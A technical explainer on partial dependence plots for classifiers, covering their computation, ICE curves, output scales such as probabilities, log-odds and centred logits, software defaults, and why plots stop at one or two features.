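# Partial dependence plots for classifiers: feature limits, class-indicator inputs and correlated data

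## What a partial dependence plot computes

A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows how a trained model's average output changes when one or two of its inputs take different values and all the other inputs stay as they are in a dataset. Analysts use it for models that have no readable formula, such as neural networks, or random forests and boosted trees, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. Friedman (2001) introduced the plot in *Greedy function approximation*, a paper mainly about gradient boosting, in which each new small tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. The plot appears in a few pages on inspecting the resulting models, but Friedman noted that it applies to any "black box" prediction method.

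One use of the plot is to check a model's behaviour. Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, give the example of a medical model in which the risk of a cardiac event falls as patients age, so either the model is unreliable or the pattern is a surprising new discovery. They also mention lenders, who may have to show a regulator that a credit model does not penalise applicants for their age or race.

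Many of these models are classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes a row of features and returns a probability for each class. A feature is one input variable, usually one column of a data table. With two classes, such as default and repayment, one probability is enough because the two sum to 1. With more classes, each has its own probability and its own curve, and analysts often average a transformed version of the probability instead, which changes the curve's shape. One-hot encoding replaces a variable that has K categories with K columns of 0s and 1s, exactly one of which is 1 in each row. Many models need this encoding because they accept only numbers. It complicates partial dependence, which is easiest to define with ordinary numeric features.

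### Fixing one feature and averaging over the rest

Let x stand for a complete row. The analyst picks a set S of features to plot, nearly always one or two, and the remaining features form the complement, C, so that each row splits into x_S and x_C. The partial dependence of f on x_S is

f_S(x_S) = E[ f(x_S, X_C) ], with the expectation taken over X_C.

The value x_S is fixed, and X_C varies according to its marginal distribution, which is the distribution of the complement features across the whole population, whatever value the chosen feature has. In practice nobody knows that distribution, and the n rows of a dataset stand in for it:

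f_S(x_S) ≈ (1/n) Σ f(x_S, x_C^(i)), summed over i = 1, …, n.

Here x_C^(i) is the set of complement values recorded in row i. Neither formula contains the recorded outcomes (who defaulted and who repaid), so partial dependence describes the fitted function but doesn't measure how well that function matches the world.

The computation takes very little code. Greenwell (2017), in *pdp*, an article on an R package of that name, gives it in roughly these steps:

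1. Copy the dataset.
2. Overwrite the chosen column with a single value v in every row, and leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the model on the altered copy.
4. Average the n outputs. The result is the height of the curve at v.
5. Repeat for every value in a grid, and plot the heights against the values.

Suppose a lender has records of six applicants, with income and debt in thousands of dollars. The lender's model gives a default probability of 0.6 if income is under 30 and debt is over 10, 0.3 if income is under 30 and debt is 10 or less, and 0.1 otherwise.

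| Applicant | Income | Debt | Output as recorded | Output with income set to 20 | Output with income set to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 25 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C | 28 | 8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| D | 50 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| E | 60 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| F | 70 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average | | | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

At an income of 20, the six outputs add up to 2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.4, so partial dependence is 0.40. At an income of 50, debt no longer matters and every row gets 0.1, so partial dependence is 0.10. It is also 0.40 at incomes of 25 and 28, and 0.10 at 60 and 70. A program that joins the six points with straight lines will draw a gentle slope from 28 to 50, although the model has a step at 30. A finer grid would show the step. Overwriting the debt column instead gives a curve that is 0.20 for debts up to 10 and 0.35 above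 that.

A categorical feature doesn't need a grid, because the average prediction is computed once for each category. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* uses a model of daily bicycle rentals with season as one feature. To get the value for summer, one sets the season to "summer" for every day in the dataset and averages the predictions. A bar chart shows the resulting four values, one per season.

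The procedure is simple but slow, since k grid values and n rows require k × n predictions. Greenwell's example uses housing data from 506 census tracts in the Boston suburbs, where the average number of rooms takes 446 distinct values. Using all of them would require 225,676 predictions for one curve. Greenwell finds that far fewer points, either evenly spaced or at chosen quantiles, give very reasonable results. For large datasets, Friedman suggested averaging over a subsample of the rows.

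For decision trees, Friedman also described a shortcut that doesn't need the data. To find the curve's height at v, the method starts at the root and works down the tree. At a split on the chosen feature, it follows the branch to which v belongs. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it at that node. The height is the weighted average of the leaves it reaches. The guide for the Python library scikit-learn, *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, lists this as the "recursion" method, the default for the tree-based models that support it, alongside the "brute" method of overwriting and averaging. According to the guide, the two should generally be close but are likely to disagree when features are correlated.

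The loan model can be written as a tree that splits first on income and then, for incomes under 30, on debt. At an income of 20, the walk reaches the debt split. Three training rows (A, B and C) reached that split, and two of them had debts over 10, so the shortcut gives 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.50, while overwriting gives 0.40. The same model can also be written as a tree that splits first on debt. All six rows pass through that split, and two of them have debts over 10, so the shortcut gives 1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.40. The two trees make identical predictions for every applicant, but the shortcut returns different curves for them because the shares at a node depend on which rows reached it. Someone who wants the quantity in the definition can select the software's brute method.

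### The lines behind the average

Averaging down a column of the table gives one point of the PDP. Reading along a row gives the output for a single applicant as income varies and debt stays fixed. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, named this line an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve and proposed plotting all n of them together. The PDP is the average of these curves at every point, so an ICE plot needs no further computation if the individual predictions from the PDP are kept.

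The six ICE curves for the loan data have two shapes. For A and B, with debts over 10, the output falls by 0.5, from 0.6 to 0.1, as income passes 30. For C, D, E and F it falls by 0.2, from 0.3 to 0.1. The PDP falls by the average of the six drops, 0.30, which doesn't match the drop for any applicant.

Each curve also passes through one point that represents a real case, at the applicant's recorded income, and Goldstein and colleagues recommend marking it with a dot. With the six recorded incomes as the grid, the plot uses 36 predictions. Six are for the applicants as recorded, and the other 30 are for invented rows, some of which may not resemble anyone who would ever apply.

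### When one curve describes the feature completely

The shape of the output as a function of x_S generally depends on the values of the complement features. Friedman offered the average only as a summary, useful when that dependence is not too strong. In two cases the shape does not depend on the complement features at all, and the curve completely describes how the output varies with the chosen feature.

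One is the additive case, in which the model is a sum of a part that depends on the chosen features and a part that depends on the rest. It takes one line:

if f(x) = g(x_S) + h(x_C), then f_S(x_S) = g(x_S) + E[h(X_C)].

The last term is the same at every x_S, so the plot is the graph of g shifted up or down. The ICE curves are then parallel.

The other case is multiplicative. If f(x) = g(x_S) · h(x_C), the same step gives f_S(x_S) = g(x_S) · E[h(X_C)], which is g stretched or shrunk by a constant factor. (Should that factor happen to be zero the plot is flat and g is lost. This cannot happen when g and h are both positive, as they can be in a model of probabilities.)

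Small changes to the loan model produce either case. Suppose the outputs for low incomes stay at 0.6 and 0.3, but the outputs for incomes of 30 or more become 0.4 if debt is over 10 and 0.1 otherwise. Reaching the income threshold then lowers everyone's probability by 0.2, and the PDP also falls by 0.2, from 0.40 to 0.20. If the outputs for higher incomes are 0.2 and 0.1 instead, everyone's probability falls to a third of its previous value, and so does the PDP, from 0.40 to about 0.13. In the original model, the probability falls to a sixth for applicants with large debts and to a third for the others, and the absolute drops also differ. The income curve is still a correct average, but it doesn't show that income matters much more for applicants with large debts.

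A real model's formula is not already separated into g and h, so Friedman proposed two checks. One is to compute partial dependence for the chosen features and for their complement, then see how closely their weighted sum or their product matches the model's output on the training data. A multiple correlation near 1 for the sum suggests an additive model. This check fails on the loan data. Two-thirds of the income curve plus twice the debt curve, minus 0.367, reproduces the outputs for all six applicants exactly, so the correlation is 1 even though the model is not additive. The model's output at incomes of 30 or more with debts over 10 makes it non-additive, but no applicant in the data has that combination.

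Friedman's other check is to pick a few rows at random, plot the output against the chosen feature for each, and compare these lines with the average. Goldstein and colleagues named such lines ICE curves more than a decade later. On the loan data, the problem shows up if the sample includes at least one of A and B and at least one of the other four. An ICE plot needs no extra computation, so it is the better of the two checks to use routinely. Whether a classifier passes either check can also depend on the scale of the output, because a model that is additive on one scale is usually not additive on another.

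### Senses of "marginal effect"

Molnar's chapter, like many other texts, describes the PDP as showing the "marginal effect" of one or two features. "Marginal" refers to the marginal distribution of X_C, over which the PDP averages. Readers from other fields may well interpret the term differently, and software sometimes computes something else.

In econometrics a marginal effect is a slope. Arel-Bundock, Greifer and Heiss (2024), in *How to Interpret Statistical Models Using marginaleffects for R and Python*, explain that "marginal" refers to a small change, and that the effect is the derivative of the prediction with respect to one feature. In their vocabulary a point on a PDP is an average of "counterfactual" predictions, made by setting a variable to the same value in every row. They complain that terminology in this area is imprecise and inconsistent across disciplines, and "marginal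 effect" is an example. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Marginal effects for non-linear prediction functions*, found that some authors use the term for the derivative and others for a forward difference, the change in prediction when the feature rises by a stated amount.

The distinction matters a lot for tree-based models, whose output is flat between steps. In the loan model, the derivative with respect to income is zero everywhere except at 30, where it does not exist, so the average slope over the six applicants is zero. Forward differences do capture an effect, since raising each income by 10 lowers the output by 0.5 for A and B, by 0.2 for C and not at all for the rest, an average change of −0.20. Statisticians also report the effect at the means, for an imaginary applicant with the average income (about 42) and the average debt (about 9.7). For that applicant, the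 extra 10 changes nothing. Scholbeck and colleagues prefer forward differences for such models and argue against summarizing any non-linear model with a single global average.

There is also the conditional average, which uses only rows that really have the feature value in question, or one close to it:

E[ f(X_S, X_C) | X_S = x_S ].

Apley and Zhu call the graph of the conditional average a marginal plot, or M plot. For the three applicants with incomes under 30, taken as one group, the average output is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3)/3 = 0.50, while partial dependence is 0.40. The extra 0.10 comes from debt, since two of these three applicants owe more than 10, compared with two of the six overall. Friedman considered the conditional average but rejected it because it counts this effect of debt as an effect of income. Even for an additive model, it does not generally return the term g unless the chosen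 features are independent of the rest.

The name "marginal plot" is therefore a poor guide to what has been plotted. Apley and Zhu point out that users of gbm, an R package for boosted trees, see it used for the PDP. In his course slides, *Marginal Effect (ME)*, Kacper Sokol uses "marginal effect" for the conditional average and warns that the name suggests the wrong distribution. In the statistics program JMP, a marginal plot averages over the other factors as if each were spread evenly across its range, according to JMP's *Marginal Model Plots* (2021). On the loan data, where debts run from 5 to 20, that puts two-thirds of the weight on debts over 10, though only a third of the applicants have them. The height at an income of 20 becomes 0.50.

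In the Python package model_diagnostics, the function compute_marginal gives the conditional average as its main result and partial dependence in a separate, optional column, according to the documentation page *calibration*. In the page's four-row example, two features rise together. From the lowest group of values to the highest, the conditional average of the predictions rises from 0.125 to 1.0, and partial dependence rises from 0.25 to 0.875.

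## Which output is averaged: probabilities, log-odds and one curve per class

The loan model in the previous section returned a probability, and its curve was an average of probabilities. Most classifiers offer other outputs as well. One is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when the probability is 0.5, negative below that and positive above. Logistic regression and most boosted classifiers add up their terms on this scale, then convert the total to a probability. Some classifiers produce a different raw score, such as a support vector machine's, which reflects how far a row lies from the boundary between the classes. Another output is the hard label, the class the model assigns to the row. If the label is coded as 1 or 0, its average is the share of rows assigned to the class coded 1.

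Any of these outputs can be averaged after overwriting a column, and authors differ on which to use. In the chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, Molnar describes the plot for a classifier as showing the probability of a class, while Greenwell calls a scale similar to the log-odds the traditional choice. The resulting curves can differ in shape and even direction.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

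Suppose a model gives two people log-odds of −4 and 0, and switching a feature from 0 to 1 adds 2 to both.

| | Log-odds, feature at 0 | Log-odds, feature at 1 | Probability, feature at 0 | Probability, feature at 1 | Gain in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | −4 | −2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Average | −2 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The average probability rises from 0.26 to 0.50. The average of the log-odds rises from −2 to 0, and these values convert to probabilities of 0.12 and 0.50. Both calculations are correct, but they average different things. The average of the log-odds is the log of the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p), and one person with very low odds lowers a geometric mean a lot.

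On the log-odds scale, the feature has the same effect on both people, so their ICE curves are parallel and the PDP describes the effect completely. On the probability scale, one person gains 0.10 and the other 0.38, so the feature interacts with the rest of the row. The model adds its terms in log-odds and has no interaction on that scale. The interaction comes from the conversion to probabilities, which is steep around 0.5 and nearly flat close to 0 and 1.

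Effects that are equal in probability can also differ in log-odds. In the additive variant of the loan model, reaching the income threshold lowered everyone's probability by 0.2, either from 0.6 to 0.4 or from 0.3 to 0.1. In log-odds, these drops are 0.81 and 1.35. Whether a classifier contains an interaction therefore depends on the scale used for its output.

*Boosting and Additive Trees*, a chapter of *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, 2009), plots log-odds throughout, including for a spam filter with 57 features, mostly word and character frequencies. The log-odds of spam rise with the frequency of "!" and "remove", and fall with that of "edu" and "hp". A version of the filter built from trees with a single split each is additive in log-odds, and it misclassified 4.7% of the test messages, against 4.5% for the full model. For the additive version,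 one log-odds curve per feature describes the effects of these four features exactly. On the probability scale, an extra exclamation mark would have a large effect for a borderline message and almost none for one that is obviously spam.

Another advantage of log-odds curves for an additive model is that they keep their shape when the dataset changes. If everyone in the data resembled person 1, the average probability would rise by 0.10, and if everyone resembled person 2, it would rise by 0.38. But the average log-odds would rise by 2 in both cases. Two analysts who apply the same model to different populations can therefore publish probability curves that look contradictory.

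Still, people usually need probabilities to make a decision. Multiplying the average probability by the number of rows gives the expected number of cases under the model. With every income set to 20, the six loan applicants have an average probability of 0.40, or 2.4 expected defaults. Average log-odds can't be converted into an expected count this way, and changes in probability too small to matter can dominate them. If one person's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.70 and another's falls from 0.02 to 0.005, the average probability rises from 0.26 to 0.35 while the average log-odds fall from −1.95 to −2.22. The two curves can move in opposite directions only if the feature raises the output for some rows and lowers it for others.

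Probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which random forests often produce, are a further problem for log-odds because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Code from an earlier version of the R package pdp, listed on RDocumentation, replaces each zero with about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ before taking logarithms. Suppose nine rows have a probability of 0.5 and a tenth has 0. The average probability is 0.45. After the replacement, the tenth row has log-odds of about −36 and the others have log-odds of 0, so the average is about −3.6, which converts to a probability of 0.03. The height of the curve therefore depends on one row and an arbitrary constant in the code.

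### Hard labels and the most common prediction

Averaging hard labels gives the share of rows that the model would put in a class. Suppose the lender labels anyone with a default probability above 0.5 as a likely defaulter. At an income of 20, the label applies to applicants A and B, a third of the six. At an income of 50, it applies to nobody, so the curve falls from 0.33 to 0. The curve doesn't show that the other four applicants' probability falls from 0.3 to 0.1, because they stay below the threshold. This discards too much information for understanding the model, but a lender who automatically rejects everyone with the label may want this curve because it gives the rejection rate.

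The label curve also shows why the class with the highest average probability need not be the one that the model predicts most often. Take three rows and two classes, A and B:

| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | A |
| Row 2 | 0.35 | 0.65 | B |
| Row 3 | 0.35 | 0.65 | B |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.45 | |

Class A has the higher average, but two of the three rows get the label B. Averaging log-odds still puts A ahead, with a result that converts to a probability of 0.64. The point where two average curves cross therefore doesn't necessarily mark the value at which the model switches its prediction. Each row has its own switching point, which an ICE plot shows.

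### One curve for each class

With more than two classes there is no single log-odds to plot. A boosted model with K classes keeps a score f_k for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_l), summed over l = 1, …, K.

As Hastie notes, adding the same amount to all K scores leaves every probability unchanged, so one class's score has no fixed meaning on its own. Requiring the K scores to sum to 0 in every row removes the ambiguity. Taking logarithms then gives log p_k = f_k − log Σ exp(f_l). If one averages this equation over the classes, the scores cancel, and the average of the log p_l is −log Σ exp(f_l). Subtracting that average from log p_k leaves

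f_k = log p_k − (1/K) Σ log p_l.

This is the centred logit. With two classes it becomes

log p − ½[log p + log(1 − p)] = ½ log(p/(1 − p)),

which is half the ordinary log-odds. A probability of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20 and a centred logit of 1.10. Someone who mistakes the 1.10 for ordinary log-odds will convert it to a probability of 0.75.

Hastie describes each f_k as an increasing function of its class's probability. That is true with two classes, but with three or more it holds only if the ratios between the other classes' probabilities stay the same. The centred logit f_k is the average of log(p_k/p_l) over all classes l, so a very unlikely class has a large influence on it. If three classes have probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, the centred logit of the first class is 0.46. If the probabilities change to 0.45, 0.54 and 0.01, it rises to 1.21, although the first class has become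 less likely and is no longer the most likely of the three. A surprising centred-logit curve is worth comparing with the probability curve.

A K-class model gives K curves for each feature. Each row's probabilities sum to 1, so the K average probabilities also sum to 1 at every point on the horizontal axis. Likewise, each row's centred logits sum to 0, so their averages do too. When the curve for one class rises, at least one other must fall, and a plot of a single class doesn't show which. For example, a lender's model might predict early repayment, repayment on time or default. If the curve for early repayment rises from 0.2 to 0.4 as income increases, the extra 0.2 could have come from a lower probability of default, which would be good for the lender, or from a lower probability of repayment on time.

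Greenwell plots partial dependence for every class in a classic dataset of 150 iris flowers, 50 from each of three species. The model is a support vector machine. Each species gets its own panel, with petal length and petal width on the axes and colour showing the centred logit. Greenwell then redraws the plots for one species, setosa, on the probability scale.

Hastie's example has more classes and messier data. It uses 9,243 questionnaires that customers filled in at shopping malls in the San Francisco Bay Area. The model predicts a person's occupation, in nine categories, from 13 other demographic answers. Training used 80% of the questionnaires, and testing used the rest. The model's error rate was 42.5%, against 69% for always guessing the most common category, professional or managerial. The error rate was lowest for retired people, students, professionals and homemakers.

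Age was the most important feature on average over the nine categories, but its importance varied widely between them. It was among the top three features for retired people, students and professionals. For homemakers it came eleventh out of 13, and sex came first. The age curves, drawn as centred logits, also differ. The curve for retired people is higher at older ages, the one for students is higher at younger ages, and the one for professionals peaks in middle age. Hastie remarks that none of this is surprising, which is reassuring because the model misclassifies more than 40% of cases. No single age curve could have shown all three patterns. Nine categories and 13 features make 117 possible curves, and the importance scores for each category are a sensible way to choose among them.

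### What software plots by default

According to its reference page, scikit-learn's *partial_dependence* uses a classifier's probabilities by default, or its raw score (called the "decision function") if it has no probabilities. Boosted classifiers are an exception, because they default to the "recursion" method, which always returns the decision function. The scikit-learn guide has an example that trains a boosted classifier on two classes and prints the partial dependence on one feature. The values begin with 2.466, which is on the log-odds scale. The reference page's own example, with only two training rows, prints −4.52 and 4.52.

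According to the same page, recursion with GradientBoostingClassifier leaves out the constant from which boosting starts. If 10% of the training rows are positive, that constant is log(0.1/0.9) = −2.20, so a plotted height of 0 stands for average log-odds of −2.20. By default the starting point is a constant, so leaving it out doesn't change the shape of the curve. If the user has supplied another model as the starting point, the shape is wrong too. The newer HistGradientBoostingClassifier does not have this problem.

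Recursion can't produce ICE curves or weighted averages, so scikit-learn switches to the "brute" method when either is requested. That method uses probabilities by default. Adding ICE curves to a plot of a boosted classifier can therefore change the vertical axis from log-odds to probabilities, even though the model hasn't changed. Setting the method to "brute" gives probabilities with or without ICE curves. With two classes, scikit-learn plots the positive one. With more than two, the user has to name a class, according to the scikit-learn guide.

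By default, the R package pdp instead plots the centred logit of the first class, according to Greenwell's *Package 'pdp'*, the manual for the version built in November 2026. The option prob = TRUE switches to probabilities, and which.class selects the class. R-universe's tutorial *Introduction to pdp* sets both options in its example of a diabetes test.

An example in the manual shows why it is wise to set the class. It uses a random forest with the classes "neg" and "pos", stored in that order, and doesn't set the class. For a random forest, the package then takes the first column of predicted probabilities, so the curve is for a negative result. A comment in the code wrongly describes it as the partial dependence of a positive test result on blood glucose.

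The meaning of "first class" also varies between types of model. For logistic regression and two-class boosted models, the package's code in *R/get_predictions.R* puts the probability of the modelled event in the first column and its complement in the second. R's logistic regression treats the second stored category as the event. With the default settings and the diabetes data, a logistic regression would therefore give the curve for a positive result, while a random forest would give the curve for a negative one. Switching between the two classes turns the curve upside down on the centred-logit scale, so an analyst comparing the models might conclude that glucose has opposite effects in them.

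Even prob = TRUE doesn't always average probabilities. For models from the boosting package gbm, the default is a separate method similar to scikit-learn's recursion (*R/partial.R*). As of January 2026, this method averages the log-odds and then converts the average to a probability. For the two people at the start of this section, it would give 0.12 and 0.50, while prob = TRUE on most other models would give 0.26 and 0.50. Setting recursive = FALSE restores the average of probabilities.

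PiML, a Python toolbox for interpretable models, calls scikit-learn's partial dependence function, but PiML's documentation is inconsistent about the output scale. In its guide *PDP (Partial Dependence Plot)*, the algorithm section gives log-odds as the output for two classes, while the usage section gives predicted probability as the default. Users can choose the scale explicitly by setting the `response_method` option.

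Another Python library, InterpretML, takes a model or its prediction function; for classification, this is the function that returns probabilities. The reference page, InterpretML's *PartialDependence*, lists no option for the scale or the class. In the Python library Alibi, the user chooses the output by supplying the prediction function. With two classes, a function that returns a decision score gives one column of output, and one that returns probabilities gives two, according to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.partial_dependence module*.

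The table gives the defaults for a two-class model and the height the curve would have if every data row had a predicted probability of 0.9 for the positive class.

| Software | Default output | Height | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, boosted classifiers | Log-odds of the positive class | 2.20, less any omitted constant | method = "brute" |
| scikit-learn, other classifiers with probabilities | Probability of the positive class | 0.90 | response_method |
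| pdp | Centred logit of the first class | 1.10 or −1.10 | prob, which.class |
| PiML | Probability or log-odds (the guide gives both) | 0.90 or 2.20 | response_method |
| InterpretML | Probability | 0.90 or 0.10, depending on the class | No option listed |

A partial dependence curve with values below 0 or above 1 can't be showing probabilities, but one that stays between 0 and 1 could show either probabilities or log-odds. The axis label should therefore name both the scale and the class.

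## Why the plots stop at one or two features

Partial dependence is defined for any number of features. To plot five at once, an analyst would overwrite five columns with one combination of grid values, average the model's outputs, and repeat this for every combination. Each extra feature in the plot leaves fewer to average over, so the result comes closer to the model itself. With every feature in the plot, there are none left to average over. The loan model has only two features, so a two-feature plot shows the whole model.

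Published plots rarely show more than two features. Friedman considered sets of one or two the most useful for graphs. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* allows for about one to three, as does R-universe's tutorial for the R package pdp. scikit-learn's plotting function accepts only single features and pairs. The limit is practical, because plots of more features are harder to draw and read, take longer to compute, and need more data.

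### Displaying a third feature

A plot of one numeric feature is a line, with the output on the vertical axis. Two numeric features take up both axes, so the output has to be shown as colour, contour lines or the height of a surface. H2O's *Partial Dependence for 2 Features Explainer Demo* uses a model of credit card default, with ten credit limits on one axis and seven education codes on the other. This gives 70 average probabilities, from 0.255 at the lowest limit and the two highest codes to 0.171 at high limits and the three lowest codes. Readers of a heatmap have to judge these numbers from shades of colour, while the peaks of a surface can hide whatever is behind them.

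Showing a third feature takes several panels. Friedman recommended a "trellis" of panels whenever one of two features is categorical, with one panel for each category and the other feature on the horizontal axis. The pdp package does something similar for three numeric features, cutting the third into overlapping intervals and drawing a two-feature plot for each. In R-universe's example with the Boston housing data, every panel has the same two features on its axes, and each covers a different range of building ages. To see the effect of age, a reader has to find the same spot in each panel and compare the colours. Adding a fourth feature with four intervals would turn a row of four panels into a grid of 16.

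Angelini, Blasilli and colleagues (2023) conclude in *A Visual Analytics Conceptual Framework for Explorable and Steerable Partial Dependence Analysis* that no existing display scales well beyond two features. They attribute this to flat pages and screens and to people's inability to deal with more than three dimensions. They also cite research that puts the practical limit of visual short-term memory at about three to seven objects.

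There is little evidence on how well people read even the simpler plots. *EUCA* (2021) reports interviews with about 30 people who saw paper mock-ups of various explanations of AI predictions. They liked the line plot for one feature, and many used it to work out how changing the feature would affect the prediction. Only a few could correctly interpret the heatmap for two features. However, the mock-ups contained placeholder values, and the study gives no error rates for either plot.

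In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues gave 20 people, half of them experts, a tool that needs no programming. Of the 20, 90% could produce and interpret a one-feature PDP, but the study didn't test two-feature plots. *FINCH* (2025) tests a display for more than two features. Its participants all had a lot of experience with machine learning, but they still found the view of interactions the hardest part.

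No published experiment seems to have measured how accurately the same people read one-feature and two-feature plots. *How Much Can We See?* (2019) also found no research on how well people combine information from more than two PDPs. Perception plausibly sets the limit at two, but the evidence for this comes from interviews and experience, not measured errors.

### The number of possible plots

A model with 30 features has 30 possible one-feature plots, 435 two-feature plots and 4,060 three-feature plots. If it predicts five classes, each with its own curve or surface, the one- and two-feature plots alone total 2,325. The five curves for a feature can share a panel, but each heatmap needs its own, which leaves 2,205 panels. Looking at each for ten seconds would take about six hours.

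The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of features. A fraud-detection dataset in the next part of this section has 397 features and therefore 78,606 pairs. That count treats every column as a feature, including the several columns that one-hot encoding can create from one categorical variable. If larger sets are included, 30 features can form more than a billion sets, which is too many to plot.

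### Computing time

With k grid values per axis, d features and n rows, overwriting and averaging takes k^d × n predictions. The table uses 100 grid values per axis, 1,000 rows and a model that makes a million predictions per second.

| Features per plot | Predictions per plot | Time per plot | Time for every such plot with 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁵ | 0.1 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 2 | 10⁷ | 10 seconds | 73 minutes |
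| 3 | 10⁹ | 17 minutes | 47 days |

Extra classes add nothing to these times if the model returns the probabilities for all of them at once.

Software reduces the computation by using coarser grids and fewer rows. The package pdp uses at most 51 values for a numeric feature by default, and R-universe's three-feature example reduces this to 10. H2O's two-feature tool defaults to 10 values per axis and a sample of 25,000 rows, so each pair still requires 2.5 million predictions. A scikit-learn example used at most 20 values for each numeric feature. Six single-feature plots of a boosted model took 0.7 seconds, while two single-feature plots and one plot of the pair took 5.3 seconds.

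Much faster algorithms now exist for models made of decision trees. *WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) describes one that treats each path from the root of a tree to a leaf separately. In the loan model, a row reaches the 0.6 leaf if its income is under 30 and its debt is over 10. Two of the six applicants meet the debt condition, whatever their income. At any income under 30, therefore, two of the six altered rows reach the 0.6 leaf and the other four reach the 0.3 leaf, which gives an average of 0.40. One count of the debts is enough for every point on the income curve, so the algorithm doesn't have to run the model on all six rows again for each point.

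Unlike Friedman's shortcut for trees, this calculation counts all the rows in the dataset, so it returns the quantity in the definition.

Suppose a model has T trees of depth D with L leaves each, and an analyst wants single-feature plots for all f features. Leaving out constant factors, the cost grows as follows:

- Overwriting and averaging: k × f × n × T × D
- Woodelf++: nTL + kTLD + TL·2^D·D

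The first formula multiplies the number of grid values by the number of rows. The second puts them in separate terms, so a finer grid adds little computation when there are many rows. They are also in separate terms for pairs of features, although the number of results to store still grows with k²f².

Wettenstein and colleagues timed their program on the fraud dataset, which has 472,432 rows, using a model with 100 trees of depth 6. They also timed scikit-learn's overwriting method and FastPD, an earlier fast algorithm for trees.

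| Plots | scikit-learn | FastPD | Woodelf++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All single features, 5 grid values | 58.5 minutes | 99 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
| All single features, 100 grid values | 19 hours (estimate) | 99 seconds | 14.8 seconds |
| All pairs, 5 grid values per axis | 35 days (estimate) | 130 seconds | 19 seconds |

The 35 days is extrapolated from ten pairs, but the gap would still be very large even if that estimate were far off. Scikit-learn's "recursion" method, which uses Friedman's shortcut, took 3.3 seconds for the single-feature plots with five grid values. This was faster than Woodelf++, but the method can return a different curve.

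On small datasets, overwriting is often good enough. Wettenstein and colleagues also used a breast cancer dataset with 455 training rows and 30 features, which form 435 pairs. With five values per axis, scikit-learn computed all the pairs in 46 seconds, and Woodelf++ took 0.7 seconds. A grid with 100 values per axis has 400 times as many points, so scikit-learn would take about five hours at the same speed.

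Trees also make very fine grids unnecessary, because the output can change only at values where a tree splits. In the fraud model, 66 such values were enough to draw every step of the curve for transaction amount, while an evenly spaced grid of 100 values missed some steps.

The running time of Woodelf++ rises steeply with tree depth, which limits the speed-up. In a separate set of runs, computing all the pairs for the fraud data took 13 seconds at depth 6 and 446 seconds at depth 10, and random forests often have much deeper trees.

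All the timings come from regression models. In a boosted classifier, the trees' contributions add up to log-odds, so a method that handles each tree separately can compute the exact average log-odds but not the average probability, because each row's contributions have to be summed before the total is converted to a probability. The same method can compute the average probability for a random forest that averages its trees' probabilities.

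For boosted trees of moderate depth, then, computing time is no longer a good reason to stop at two features. Woodelf++ calculated the interactions within every possible set of features, for all the rows of the fraud data, in under five minutes. Storing the results for each row would have taken 125 GB, so the researchers kept only averages. Neural networks, support vector machines and other models without tree structure still need the full number of predictions. For them, single-feature plots are usually quick and a few pairs are manageable, but a fine grid over three features can take a very long time.

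### Few rows behind each point

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 rows and an analyst divides each feature's range into ten bins. With one feature, each bin has an average of 1,000 rows. Two features give 100 cells averaging 100 rows each, three give 1,000 cells averaging 10, and four give 10,000 cells averaging one.

The average at each grid point still uses all 10,000 rows, but the training data may contain hardly any cases near that combination of values, so the model's output there may be little more than a guess. The plot looks just as smooth there as it does where training cases are plentiful.

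Real data are rarely spread evenly, so some cells contain far fewer points than the average. Scikit-learn's bicycle rental example has 3,476 hourly records, only one of which is for heavy rain. In a plot of season against weather, at least three of the four cells for heavy rain would have no data. The example avoids this by merging heavy rain with ordinary rain. Correlated features leave even more cells empty, including some in the middle of the plot.

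A plot of one or two features can easily show where the data are. Friedman marked each tenth of the data along the horizontal axis, and a scatterplot can show where the data lie for a pair of features. The pdp package can also restrict a two-feature grid to the convex hull of the recorded values, which is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. This removes empty corners but leaves any gaps inside the band.

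### Choosing which features to plot

Most analysts first rank the features by importance, then plot the few at the top. An importance score measures how much a feature contributes to the model's predictions or accuracy. For trees, a common score is the total reduction in training error from splits on that feature. Greenwell describes ranking and then plotting as the usual sequence, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, shows plots for the top three predictors.

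In one example, Friedman modeled the titanium content of 13,317 garnets using 11 inputs, which allow 66 possible plots of single features and pairs. He showed six, for the three most influential inputs (gallium, zirconium and manganese oxide) and the three pairs they form. Showing only the most influential features works well if a few dominate. In another of his examples, an artificial function of ten inputs, no small group of inputs dominated, and he thought it unlikely that any series of such plots would reveal the function's full form.

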